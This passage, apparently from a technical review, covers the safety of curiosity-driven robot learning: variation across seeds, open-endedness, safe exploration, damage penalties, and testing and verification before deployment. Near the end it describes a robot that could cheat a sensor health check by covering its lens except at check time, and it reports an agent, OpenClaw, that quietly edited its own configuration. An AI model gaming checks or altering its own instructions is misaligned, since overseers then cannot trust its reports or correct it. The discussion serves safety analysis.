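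Experiments on unsupervised RL usually report how much ground a robot covered or how many tasks it later solved. They seldom measure how often different random seeds lead to the same behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested testing this directly by training a system for a while, splitting it into several copies with different seeds, and measuring how much their behaviour diverges. Splitting a curious robot's training at different points would show how late in training a change of seed can still affect what it learns.

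Seeds also matter a great deal when people do set a task. *SPIRE* (2024) trained simulated robot arms by combining planning, imitation and RL. On a tool-hanging task, the arm never succeeded with one of the five seeds and succeeded in 6% of attempts with another, but it succeeded in at least 82% with each of the other three. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach goals on a grid of 64 squares. Their final success rates ranged from about 26% to 67% although their training records looked similar, so watching the training would not have shown which agents would do well.

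The seed can also affect the style of movement. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tested 100 seeds on simulated walking and running, with a reward for doing the task. Some runs settled on gaits that earned less reward than the best ones but that no small change could improve.

The random seed used in training can also affect robots that learn by imitation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a low-cost robot arm to copy recorded demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, four versions of one policy, each trained with a different seed, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. They differed mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. For another policy, results varied no more between seeds than they would between repeated tests of a single trained version.

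Some kinds of training give much more consistent results. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured the variation between seeds for agents that learned to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data, and found typical differences of only about 3 to 8 percentage points. This may be partly because the agents could not change their own data by exploring. However, the imitating arm also learned from fixed data, and one of its policies varied widely.

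A few runs are also not enough to show how much results vary. *CRAX* (2026) used 20 random seeds, one per run, on each of eight simulated tasks with task rewards. With two runs, the margin of error on the average score was about 90% of the score. It fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five. Dean and colleagues ran each method three times, so a fourth run could easily have behaved differently. If an unwanted behaviour appears in one run in ten, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs.

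### Does constant novelty rule out prediction?

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that some systems are inherently unpredictable. They call these systems open-ended, using the definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). They focus mainly on agents built on language models, but count robotics among the high-stakes uses.

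The definition involves an observer who watches the system until time $t$ and then predicts what it will do at a later time $T$. Let $L(t,T)$ be the expected error of that prediction. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later time $T'$ such that

$$L(t,T') > L(t,T)$$

This means that an observer who stops learning will always find something later that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if watching for longer helps, so that for $t < t' < T$

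$$L(t',T) < L(t,T)$$

An open-ended system meets both conditions. Sheth and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended and that engineers cannot remove it. If the system keeps learning, a safety check can also go out of date.

The conclusion follows mostly from how novelty is defined here. By that definition, a system that keeps producing novelty must eventually behave in ways that an observer who has stopped learning cannot predict. The argument does not establish that any particular robot is such a system, or that the behaviour the observer fails to predict is dangerous.

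The definition also admits some very dull systems. Imagine a robot that paces a long corridor. Every minute it drifts a tenth of the way back to the middle and takes a random step, and the units make its average squared distance from the middle equal to 1. The best prediction of its position $k$ minutes ahead has an average squared error of

$$1 - 0.81^{k}$$

The error is 0.19 after one minute, 0.88 after ten and 0.99997 after fifty. It never stops rising, and an observer who watches longer always does better, so this robot meets both conditions. Yet the robot learns nothing, and anyone can confidently predict that it will usually be near the middle of the corridor, so knowing that an error keeps growing is of little use unless it grows large enough to matter.

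A learning robot may also stop producing new behaviour. In a closed room with a fixed set of objects, a robot rewarded for prediction error can eventually learn to predict nearly everything it sees. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in simulation on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They expect POET, a system that generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, to level off too once its walkers can cross every terrain it can represent.

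Real homes are less closed, because people bring in shopping, pets and visitors. Running out of new things to explore can also be a problem, because that is when Dean and colleagues' reward most favours a crackling microphone.

In the noisy-TV problem, a curious robot can become too predictable. If it spends all day in front of a flickering screen, its location is easy to predict, but it is of little use. Hughes and colleagues point out that random static stops being novel to an observer who has learned its statistics, even though each frame differs from the last.

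### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues raised the underlying worry six years before Sheth and colleagues, in a comparison of directed and open-ended search. In a directed search, the designer turns the goal into a score, such as a point for each plate in the rack. In an open-ended search, the designer chooses incentives in the hope that something useful will emerge, much as a government regulates an economy without deciding what each company makes. This indirect influence can produce results the designer would never have thought of, but it also makes the results harder to control.

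Ecoffet and colleagues gave examples from biology in which control succeeded and failed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can steer the products of an undirected process. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused widespread ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The researchers did not conclude that control is hopeless. They thought that open-ended searches might have large-scale regularities that designers could predict and use, and they left this as a question for experiments.

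Sheth and colleagues go further and argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They support this with examples, mostly from software agents, but do not prove it.

Results from robotics suggest that the trade-off is less strict. Schwarke and colleagues' curious robot learned to open doors only when they limited its curiosity to the door, and Tirinzoni and colleagues got far more useful behaviour from their humanoid by keeping it close to human movement. Both teams gave up variety that was of little use to them. The trade-off matters when a restriction also removes behaviours that would have been useful, and designers may not know in advance which ones those are.

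### What a task reward would change

Agents with a task reward also surprise their designers. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had the simple goal of winning. Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that experts considered unlikely, and new versions could beat even people who had studied the earlier ones. Spectators could reasonably expect it to win without being able to predict its moves.

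A good task reward therefore lets people predict the result without knowing how the agent will achieve it. Schwarke and colleagues' robots held the door open in different poses, but the door was open whenever training succeeded. The prediction fails if the reward is badly written, as it was for the boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race. Even then, the designers knew what result they wanted and could see that the boat had not achieved it.

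Intrinsic rewards also allow predictions, but less helpful ones. A designer can be fairly sure that eight skills will be easy to tell apart, or that a robot rewarded for prediction error will seek out things it cannot predict. The designer can then check a particular home for possible sources of trouble, such as radios, flickering screens and loose cables. But the owner can know that the skills will differ without knowing whether any of them involves throwing glasses.

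Chance and the designer's limited knowledge also make it hard to predict what a robot will learn from task rewards, and experiments suggest that chance can be just as important there as in unsupervised RL. Behaviours can also tie for the same score when there is a task, but they are usually different ways of doing the same job. Without a task, tied behaviours may have nothing in common except their score.

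The changing reward is more closely tied to curiosity, and it stops affecting behaviour once the policy is frozen. The designers may not have been able to predict what the robot would learn, but they can then watch what it does before they sell it. If a robot keeps learning from curiosity in someone's home, its behaviour can keep changing after the designers have stopped watching.

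## Can a robot explore without damaging itself or the people near it?

A robot that keeps learning in someone's home has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them may break things or hurt people. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions during training while staying within limits on harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that safe exploration is impossible for one idealised kind of agent. Real robots can do better, but people first have to tell them something about what is dangerous.

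### An agent that has to try everything

The theorem applies to agents that are certain to become optimal in the long run, whatever world they are in. In symbols, the agent must satisfy

$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and sensed before step $t$. $V^{\pi}$ is its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. The condition must hold with probability 1 in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It compares the agent's expected reward only with the best still achievable, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken two legs meets the condition if no other policy could do better from there.

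Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings almost the highest possible reward forever. This assumption seems mild for a household robot.

The central step is that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a robot has struck its camera ten times and gained nothing. A computer could describe a world that looks exactly like the real one until the eleventh blow, which brings the highest reward for ever. The robot's experience doesn't rule out that world. If the robot stopped after ten blows, it would miss the reward and so would not become optimal in that world. It therefore has to strike again, and the same reasoning applies to the twelfth blow. The robot can leave longer and longer gaps between attempts, but it can never stop.

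If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the robot's chance of survival is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500, and it keeps falling towards zero. The robot can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which the researchers call being incapacitated. With probability 1, it is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated.

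The proof works for any event, so an agent of this kind would eventually either break its camera or lose any real chance of breaking it, even if it got no reward for noise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

An agent that weighs drawbacks against benefits can also give up on such questions. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always earns a reward of 0.5. The second earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts earning. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the second action still earns nothing at step 100, any later attempt is worth less than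 0.46, so the agent stops trying it, even though it may miss the larger reward.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, such as a person, do its exploring. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for a while, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs. Because there is only a limited amount to learn, the chance of handing over falls towards zero. The researchers proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor.

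A simplified version of the Mentee agent ran on a simulated grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and better than three agents that explore thoroughly enough to become optimal. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

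The mentor does not have to be skilled, but it must reliably avoid the harm in question. Mentee can still destroy itself, because the mentor protects it only while it explores. At other times, Mentee will take a deadly action if it wrongly rates that action as good.

### Why real robots are not doomed

Real robots may not become optimal in every possible world, and their owners do not need them to. A robot that never hits its camera does badly only in worlds where hitting cameras earns a large reward. The theorem also describes what happens eventually but gives no timescale, and a robot with a frozen policy stops exploring long before then.

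Being incapacitated can also be less serious than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues chose the word with people and autopilots in mind, since both would have to lose a great many abilities before they could no longer destroy themselves. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program. Engineers can often remove one way of doing damage without limiting the robot much. For instance, the robot arm that explores by tapping objects cannot hit harder than its spring allows.

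The theorem matters more as a warning about a common assumption in reinforcement learning research, that an agent can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake. A robot cannot recover from a broken microphone until somebody repairs it.

### Five minutes of learning

A learning robot can quickly wear out its parts, including its sensors, even when it gets no reward for damaging them. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, studied Leo, a small two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. With a pre-programmed controller, Leo could walk for more than eight hours without a breakdown. When it learned to walk from scratch, parts failed after about five minutes. The weak parts were the gearboxes, the joint-angle sensors and the pressure sensors in the feet.

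Leo had a task reward for walking, but its program also began by overestimating the reward for every action. The estimate for an action fell once Leo had tried it and received less than predicted, so the program favoured untried actions. At first this made Leo switch rapidly between random movements, which repeatedly reversed the load on its gears.

To find out how much damage these movements did, Meijdam tested real gearboxes. Three that received random voltages lasted 3.4 hours on average. Two that received voltages that could change only gradually had not failed when Meijdam stopped the tests after about 17 hours. Smoother movement helped, but even the gearboxes that received random voltages lasted much longer than five minutes, so Meijdam concluded that random movements explained little of Leo's short life. Falls and hard footsteps may explain more of it, since in earlier work Leo needed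 about 5,000 falls to learn a stable walk.

Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, then compared nine ways of exploring. They ran each method 50 times on a simulated Leo to avoid damaging the real one. The table shows average results for five of the methods.

| How the robot explored | Gears worn out | Falls | Walking score |
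|---|---|---|---|
| Always took the action that looked best | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| Took a random action 5% of the time | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Changed the voltage only in small steps | 2 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Added slowly drifting noise to the best action | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| Combined small steps with drifting noise | 3 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

No method was best at protecting both the gears and the rest of the robot. Small voltage changes spare the gears because the motors seldom reverse suddenly, but the robot may need a sudden reversal to catch itself when it stumbles. The method with the best walking score caused eight times as many falls as always taking the action that looked best.

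The comparison between methods is more reliable than the number of worn-out gears. Koryakovskiy and colleagues calculated wear with a method based on Meijdam's, and Meijdam's real gearboxes lasted about 40 times longer than the better of two predictions. The simulation also left out some kinds of damage, such as damage from Leo's heel hitting the floor. Still, the simulation shows that engineers have to decide which parts they most want to protect before choosing how a robot should explore.

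### When surprise makes a hard blow worthwhile

Wear also motivated the DeepMind study of a robot hand pressing a foam block, *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers could not simply weaken the motors, because some jobs, such as hammering a nail, need a large force for a moment. Instead they penalised impact, which they defined as the increase in force $m$ from one step to the next. For a single fingertip, the penalty is

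$$r_{\text{impact}} = -\bigl(1-a(m)\bigr)\,m \qquad a(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2(m-2)}}$$

Here $a$ is the acceptability of the impact, which is close to 1 for a light touch and close to 0 for a hard blow. The penalty is 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton and almost 5 for an impact of 5 newtons.

A simulated hand trained with this penalty and a task reward, but no curiosity, learned to avoid touching anything because it was penalised for contact before it discovered the reward for pressing the block. The researchers therefore wanted to reward the hand for surprising contacts. They trained networks to predict the penalty and measured surprise as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability density the networks assigned to the penalty the hand then received.

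But adding this surprise directly to the penalty would have made hard impacts acceptable whenever they were surprising enough. The researchers changed the formula to

$$r = a'\,(-\log p) + (1-a')\,r_{\text{impact}}$$

where $a'$ is the acceptability of the penalty. For a light touch, $a'$ is close to 1 and the hand earns nearly the full reward for surprise. For a hard blow, $a'$ is close to 0 and the hand gets little except the penalty. The table uses the settings from the physical hand and assumes, for simplicity, that every impact is equally surprising, with $-\log p = 6$.

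| Impact | Penalty | Penalty plus surprise | Changed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 newton | −0.12 | 5.88 | 5.64 |
| 3 newtons | −2.64 | 3.36 | −1.84 |
| 5 newtons | −4.99 | 1.01 | −4.98 |

With simple addition, the hand would still get a net reward from a 5-newton blow. With the changed formula, the surprise would have to exceed 5,000 before such a blow produced any reward. A very confident prediction that turned out badly wrong could conceivably produce that much surprise. But acceptability falls much faster than surprise can grow, so for a 10-newton blow the surprise would have to exceed 200 million.

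The researchers also let simulated hands explore without a task. When the only reward was for surprise about movement in general, the hardest impact in each attempt was typically between 5 and 15 newtons, compared with 0 to 5 newtons with the impact penalty. On the physical hand, the impact often exceeded 5 newtons when agents with a standard curiosity reward touched the block.

This protection depends on force sensors and on someone deciding how much force is acceptable. Ideally, that limit should reflect the probability of damage, but the researchers did not have enough data on actual damage to estimate that probability.

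### A control layer that learning cannot change

Another protection is a fixed program between the learning agent and the motors. Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014), in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, built one for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid with cables in its shoulders. Without it, badly chosen commands can break the cables and disable the robot.

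The learning agent chooses a target posture $q^*$, and the fixed layer moves the robot's joints $q$ according to

$$M\ddot{q} + C\dot{q} + K(q - q^*) = \sum_i f_i$$

The left side behaves like a weight on a damped spring that pulls the robot towards the target. The forces $f_i$ on the right push it away from joint limits, overstretched cables and collisions. These forces are virtual, and the program calculates them from a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings. The agent can request any posture, but the robot should stop before reaching a dangerous one.

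In one experiment, the physical robot explored 81 arm postures, with 16 possible moves from each. Its reward was the amount by which each result changed its estimate of where a move would end. The reward was 0.020 the first time a move ended in the expected place and 0.049 if it ended somewhere unexpected. An agent with this reward tried every move in about half the time taken by an agent that always chose the move it had tried least.

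Over 4,000 moves, the robot also kept returning to those that ran into the safety constraints, because the constraint forces pushed the arm somewhere other than its target. Without the safety layer, these moves would have been the most likely to break a cable. This is evidence from a physical robot that curiosity can draw an agent towards actions that would damage it. But the layer helped make the moves surprising, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot would have sought out a cable that was about to snap.

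The layer works from the first movement, before the agent has learned anything, but it protects only what is in its model. Frank and colleagues included a work table, so the program pushed the robot's hands away from it. To protect someone walking past, a similar robot would need to detect the person, add them to the model and react in time. The layer also relies on the joint sensors to locate the robot's body. If a sensor gave a wrong reading, the program might move a hand into the table while calculating that the hand was well clear of it.

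### A cost limit on every skill

*URSA* (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition) is a method that lets a robot learn many skills directly on hardware. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used it to train a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, for five hours, or about 360,000 steps at 20 commands a second. The robot was also rewarded for walking forwards steadily, so its exploration was not entirely free. The researchers note that an earlier method, off-DADS, had already discovered skills on real four-legged robots without any task reward.

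People first define a cost $c$, which is zero or negative when the robot is in a safe state and positive when it is not. In the walking experiment, safe meant upright. For every skill $z$, the method then tries to keep the expected discounted cost from the present situation $s$ at or below zero:

$$C(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i c_{t+i}\right] \le 0$$

The robot learned gaits that ranged from crouching with its body near the ground to brisk walking. When the researchers disabled some of its joints or legs, this variety helped it find a gait that still worked. On the real robot, URSA did better than the comparison method for three of five kinds of damage, although each result came from only two runs. Exploration can also help a robot cope with damage. A person still had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area.

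The cost limit does not rule out falls. Suppose each upright step costs −0.1, each step on the ground costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. These values are made up but fit the definition. A robot that always stays upright has a total cost of −10. If it falls now and lies on the ground for 20 steps, or one second, before getting up for good, the total is about +10, which is above the limit of zero. But if the chance of that fall is just under one in two, the expected total is below zero, so the limit allows the risk. The limit even allows a fall that is certain to happen, if the robot gets up within nine steps.

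Designers could close this gap by giving upright steps a cost of exactly zero. Any chance of falling would then put the total above the limit. But a robot that is still learning to stand can hardly meet such a strict limit. URSA's training program instead gives more weight to safety when the estimated cost is too high, and less when it is not. The estimate depends on data about what leads to a fall, so the robot will probably fall a few times first. Also, the cost in this example measures how long the robot spends on the ground, but most of the damage happens on impact.

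### Examples, styles and a safe policy to return to

Some dangers are easier to show than to put into a formula. Kim and colleagues, who found that a simulated four-legged robot moved mainly by rolling, trained a network on videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour. Yang and colleagues used foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text or images, to judge how well a situation matches what people want. In both methods, the judgement becomes a score $g$ that adjusts the reward for travelling:

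$$r = g \cdot (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

If running scores 1 and rolling scores 0.1, the robot has to roll ten times as far to get the same reward. This steers it away from rolling without anyone having to describe the movement joint by joint. But the score depends on the judgement behind it, so a danger that does not appear in the videos or the written description may get a high score. The robot may also find unsafe movements that the network wrongly scores as safe. Human judges made a similar mistake with the claw that hovered between the camera and the object.

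*Divide, Discover, Deploy* combines skill discovery with a style reward, which encourages a four-legged robot to move in a way that suits its body, and with penalties for movements that could strain it. The robot learned in simulation, where falls could not damage it, and its skills then worked on a physical robot. The physical robot can run a frozen policy, so it does not have to explore. The designers had to know beforehand what good movement looks like, and they needed a simulator close enough to reality.

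A robot that has to explore outside the simulator can start with a cautious policy that people already trust. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the robot tries new behaviour as long as its model predicts that it can stay within the safety limits, and switches to the cautious policy when the model cannot rule out a violation.

This works only if the robot switches to the cautious policy early enough. For example, an arm that moves towards someone at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second each second needs 10 centimetres to stop. If it makes 20 decisions a second, it can travel another 5 centimetres before it reacts. The cautious policy therefore has to take over at least 15 centimetres from the person, and farther away if the person is also moving towards the arm.

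### Who lists the dangers?

Each of these protections depends on someone having thought of the danger. In the physical experiments, the researchers planned for hard impacts, overstretched cables, collisions and falls, but not for a hand over the lens or a loose microphone cable. The table shows what each protection would need to prevent a robot from spoiling its own sensors.

| Protection | What people provide | What it would need to protect a sensor |
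|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Someone who avoids the harm | A mentor who never mishandles the sensors |
| Impact penalty | Force sensors and a scale of acceptable impacts | A further penalty for gentle interference, such as covering the lens |
| Fixed control layer | A model of the robot and its surroundings | A forbidden zone around each sensor |
| Cost limit | A definition of safe states | A measure of the sensor's condition |
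| Videos or foundation models | Examples or descriptions of bad behaviour | Examples of robots interfering with sensors |
| Cautious policy | A trusted policy and limits on harm | A model that predicts damage to sensors |

Leaving sensors off the list is more serious than leaving off most other parts, because the protections rely on sensors. If a force sensor fails and always reads zero, the hand receives no impact penalty however hard it presses. A robot with a faulty tilt sensor might count as upright while lying on its side.

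A more general rule would be to allow only actions that the robot can undo. Koryakovskiy and colleagues describe an older method that restricts a robot to policies from which it can always return to where it started. Nobody would have to list broken microphones, cameras and legs separately, since the robot can't repair any of them. But the method needs a model of the robot's world and an estimate of how uncertain the model's predictions are. The model would have to include whether each sensor works, or a robot with a broken microphone would seem to have returned to its starting point. The rule would not prevent reversible tampering, such as covering the lens, and it could forbid useful actions that can't be undone, such as cracking an egg.

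Robots could also learn from data where the limits lie, which Grillotti and colleagues suggest as future work, but a robot learns about a limit most directly by crossing it. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, whose parents let them risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. A robot could similarly start with cheap, replaceable microphones in a room without people, and move into a home only after it had learned what breaks the microphones.

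### A penalty for damaged sensors

Designers could add the condition of the sensors to the reward. Suppose the household robot has a small loudspeaker that plays a short tone at random moments. A program compares the recording with what an intact microphone would have picked up, and gives the microphone a health score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{curiosity}} - \beta\,(1-h)$$

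where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With Dean and colleagues' method, a crackling microphone would earn about 0.69 per step, compared with perhaps 0.05 for an intact one in a familiar home. If the crackling lowers $h$ to 0.6, the penalty outweighs the extra reward when $\beta$ is more than 1.6.

The right value of $\beta$ is hard to choose because the test may not detect every fault equally well. If a fault earns the same reward but lowers $h$ only to 0.95, $\beta$ has to be about 13. With a penalty that strong, harmless background noise that lowers $h$ to 0.9 in a kitchen would reduce the robot's reward by 1.3 per step. The robot would learn to stay out of the kitchen, much as the simulated hand learned to avoid all contact.

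An alternative, based on DeepMind's changed formula, is to reduce the reward for surprise as the sensor gets worse. Multiplying the reward by $h$ would not be enough, because at a health score of 0.6 the robot would still earn 0.41 per step from the crackling microphone, about eight times as much as from an intact one. The program would have to cut the reward by more than 90%, for example by switching it off whenever $h$ falls below 0.9. The robot would then gain nothing from the crackling, but it would still gain from any fault that the test missed.

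The robot might also learn to cheat the test. If the program checked the camera at the same time every minute, the robot could cover the lens for most of the minute and uncover it just before the check. Random timing makes this harder. But the health score is calculated from sensor readings, so the robot can tamper with it too, for instance by holding the loudspeaker against a damaged microphone so that the tone drowns out the crackling.

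A penalty also teaches the robot only after something has gone wrong. This is enough for tampering the robot can undo, such as covering the lens, but a sturdy guard over the microphone would protect it from permanent damage more reliably.

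## Can the behaviour be checked before the robot is put to use?

Guards and penalties can make a learning robot safer, but its maker still needs to know how the finished robot behaves. This is easiest to find out if the policy is frozen, because the maker can then install the same network in every robot and the results of laboratory tests apply to all the copies. The maker can use the same tests whether the robot learned its movements from curiosity or from a task reward.

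Test results for one network don't apply to others, so a second training run with a different random seed needs its own tests. A robot's gears also wear and its lenses get dirty, which changes both the input to a frozen policy and the effect of its commands. A careful maker would therefore test worn robots as well as new ones.

A robot that keeps learning has a slightly different network after every update, so test results from an earlier version can go out of date.

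### How many faultless trials are enough?

A robot that carries 50 glasses across a kitchen without breaking one might still break about 6% of the glasses it carries. If it fails with probability $p$ on each trip and the trips are independent, its chance of $n$ faultless trips is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

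The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 50 trips, the rule gives 6% and the exact answer is 5.8%.

If the successes of Schwarke and colleagues' physical robot count as 15 independent door openings and five package deliveries, the exact 95% upper bounds on its failure rate are 18% for doors and 45% for packages. The robot may well be much more reliable than that, but there were too few attempts to show it.

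The rule also applies only if the trials resemble normal use. If the robot crossed the same dry floor with the same glass on all 50 trips, the trials provide little evidence of how it would behave on a wet floor or near a running child.

Serious injuries have to be much rarer than broken glasses, so checking that they are rare enough takes far more testing. The table is based on a hypothetical maker that sells 100,000 robots, each working two hours a day. The maker tests 100 robots by running them day and night, and they pass only if none injures anyone.

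| Highest acceptable injury rate | Injuries a year at that rate | Injury-free testing needed | Time needed with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 7,300 | 30,000 hours | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 73 | 3 million hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | fewer than 1 | 300 million hours | 342 years |

One injury during the test would raise the 3 million hours in the middle row to about 4.7 million. Even a robot ten times safer than that row requires would have a 26% chance of injuring someone during the first 3 million hours. The test would also need people near the robot, which would expose them to the danger the maker is trying to measure.

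Makers can shorten the test by counting something more common than injuries, such as hard collisions. If one hard collision in 1,000 injures someone, a limit of one injury per million hours corresponds to one hard collision per 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours without a hard collision would be enough. But the maker then has to know how often hard collisions cause injuries, and a robot that behaves in new ways may cause new kinds of injury.

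Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also conclude that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. They point out that a policy affects which situations arise, so small errors can build up and cause an accident only after a long run.

### When a certificate expires

Every update to the policy restarts the count of trials. If a robot changes its policy each night and its maker can run 50 trials a day, the upper bound stays at about 6% however many years the testing continues. Trials from before an update still count only if the maker has reason to believe that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

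Sheth and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an inspector at time $t$ expects from behaviour $A$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable level. A safety certificate fails if there are later times $t'$ and $t^*$, with $t < t' < t^*$, for which

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

For example, an inspector in January might expect the robot to behave acceptably in February but too dangerously in December. A certificate based on the behaviour expected in February would then be wrong by December.

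Both estimates in the formula use what the inspector knows in January, so an inspector who looked far enough ahead could avoid the mistake by issuing a certificate that expires before December. The problem is worse if nobody in January has imagined what the robot will learn, and the inspector therefore expects it to be safe in December too. The formula does not cover that case, but the case fits the researchers' wider argument that constant novelty makes behaviour hard to predict.

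In another case described by Sheth and colleagues, a software agent called OpenClaw reportedly set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

Even with regular retests, such changes can go unnoticed for longer than the time between tests. Suppose a maker retests a learning robot every month with 50 trials, and the robot's failure rate rises from zero to 1% between two tests. Each later test has only about a 40% chance of producing a failure, so the maker would take about two months on average to notice the change.

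One solution is to separate learning from use. Robots in people's homes run a frozen policy and record their experience, while the maker trains a new version elsewhere and sends it to every robot once it has passed its tests. The robots then adapt more slowly to their homes, but their behaviour changes only when the maker updates them. Each version still needs testing because even a harmless-looking update can make a network forget something it had learned (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Safe Model Updates*).

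### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly cover easy situations. A search program instead looks for conditions in which the robot fails, usually in simulation, where a crash does no harm.

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes how engineers used Surrealist, a tool that searches for failures in simulation, to test robots that navigate around obstacles. All the engineers rated it effective at uncovering unknown failures, and participants said the simulated failures matched ones they had seen on real robots. These are the engineers' opinions and do not measure how many accidents the tool would prevent. More than a third of the participants said that turning a real failure into a starting point for a search took a lot of effort.

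Failures in a simulator often don't occur on the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that corrects for this. The method starts with the risk of failure in a substitute that is easier to test, such as a simulator, and learns a correction from a few tests of the target system. For example, a simulator might predict that a robot will slip on wet tiles 30% of the time. If the real robot slips 10 percentage points less often than predicted on similar floors, the corrected estimate for wet tiles is 20%. The method then chooses further tests that are likely to reveal different kinds of failure. In driving, object handling and four-legged walking, it found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other search methods.

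Designers can use such a search to find faults and fix them, but not to measure how often the robot fails. The $3/n$ rule requires trials that represent normal use, whereas a search picks difficult ones. A robot that fails twenty times in a search may still fail very rarely in a home, and finding no failures does not prove that the failure rate is low.

Some methods also map where failures begin. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure and fits a model of the risk on either side. A maker could use this model to set limits on the robot's use.

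A search can find only failures caused by conditions that the testers let it vary. If they vary the floor, the lighting and the furniture but always simulate a clean camera, the search won't show what the robot does when its lens is covered. Testers can also simulate a black image, an image that stops updating or a crackling microphone. This is an easy way to find out whether a frozen policy becomes dangerous when a sensor fails, even if nobody knows how likely the failure is.

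### Proving that a policy avoids an action

Formal verification replaces a sample of trials with a mathematical proof. In the simplest version, engineers specify a range of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$. If $f$ is the policy, they try to prove that

$$f(x) \notin Y \quad\text{for every } x \in X$$

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The range $X$ contains every set of laser distance readings close to the true ones, and the unsafe output is the command to move forward. A successful proof covers all the readings in the range, including ones that would never have come up in a test.

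The time needed to check an ordinary neural network exactly can grow exponentially with the network's size. Many tools therefore calculate bounds that are quicker to find but wider than necessary. For example, a tiny network might read a distance $d$ and brake whenever $d - 0.9d$ is above zero. For distances between 1 and 2 metres, the result lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so the robot always brakes. A quick tool might bound the two parts separately, giving 1 to 2 for the first and 0.9 to 1.8 for the second. By those bounds the difference could be as low as −0.8, so the tool could not certify that the robot brakes.

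The usual remedy is to divide the range. If the tool splits the metre into ten equal pieces, the worst result in any piece is 0.01, and the tool can now prove that the robot brakes. But a policy with ten inputs might need ten pieces for each input, which makes 10 billion combinations, and a camera image has thousands of inputs.

PT-LiRPA, a method Marzari and others published in 2025, reduces this problem by bounding the probability of an unsafe action within the range instead of ruling one out with certainty. It does not assume a particular kind of sensor noise. Marzari and colleagues present it as a way to verify larger policies.

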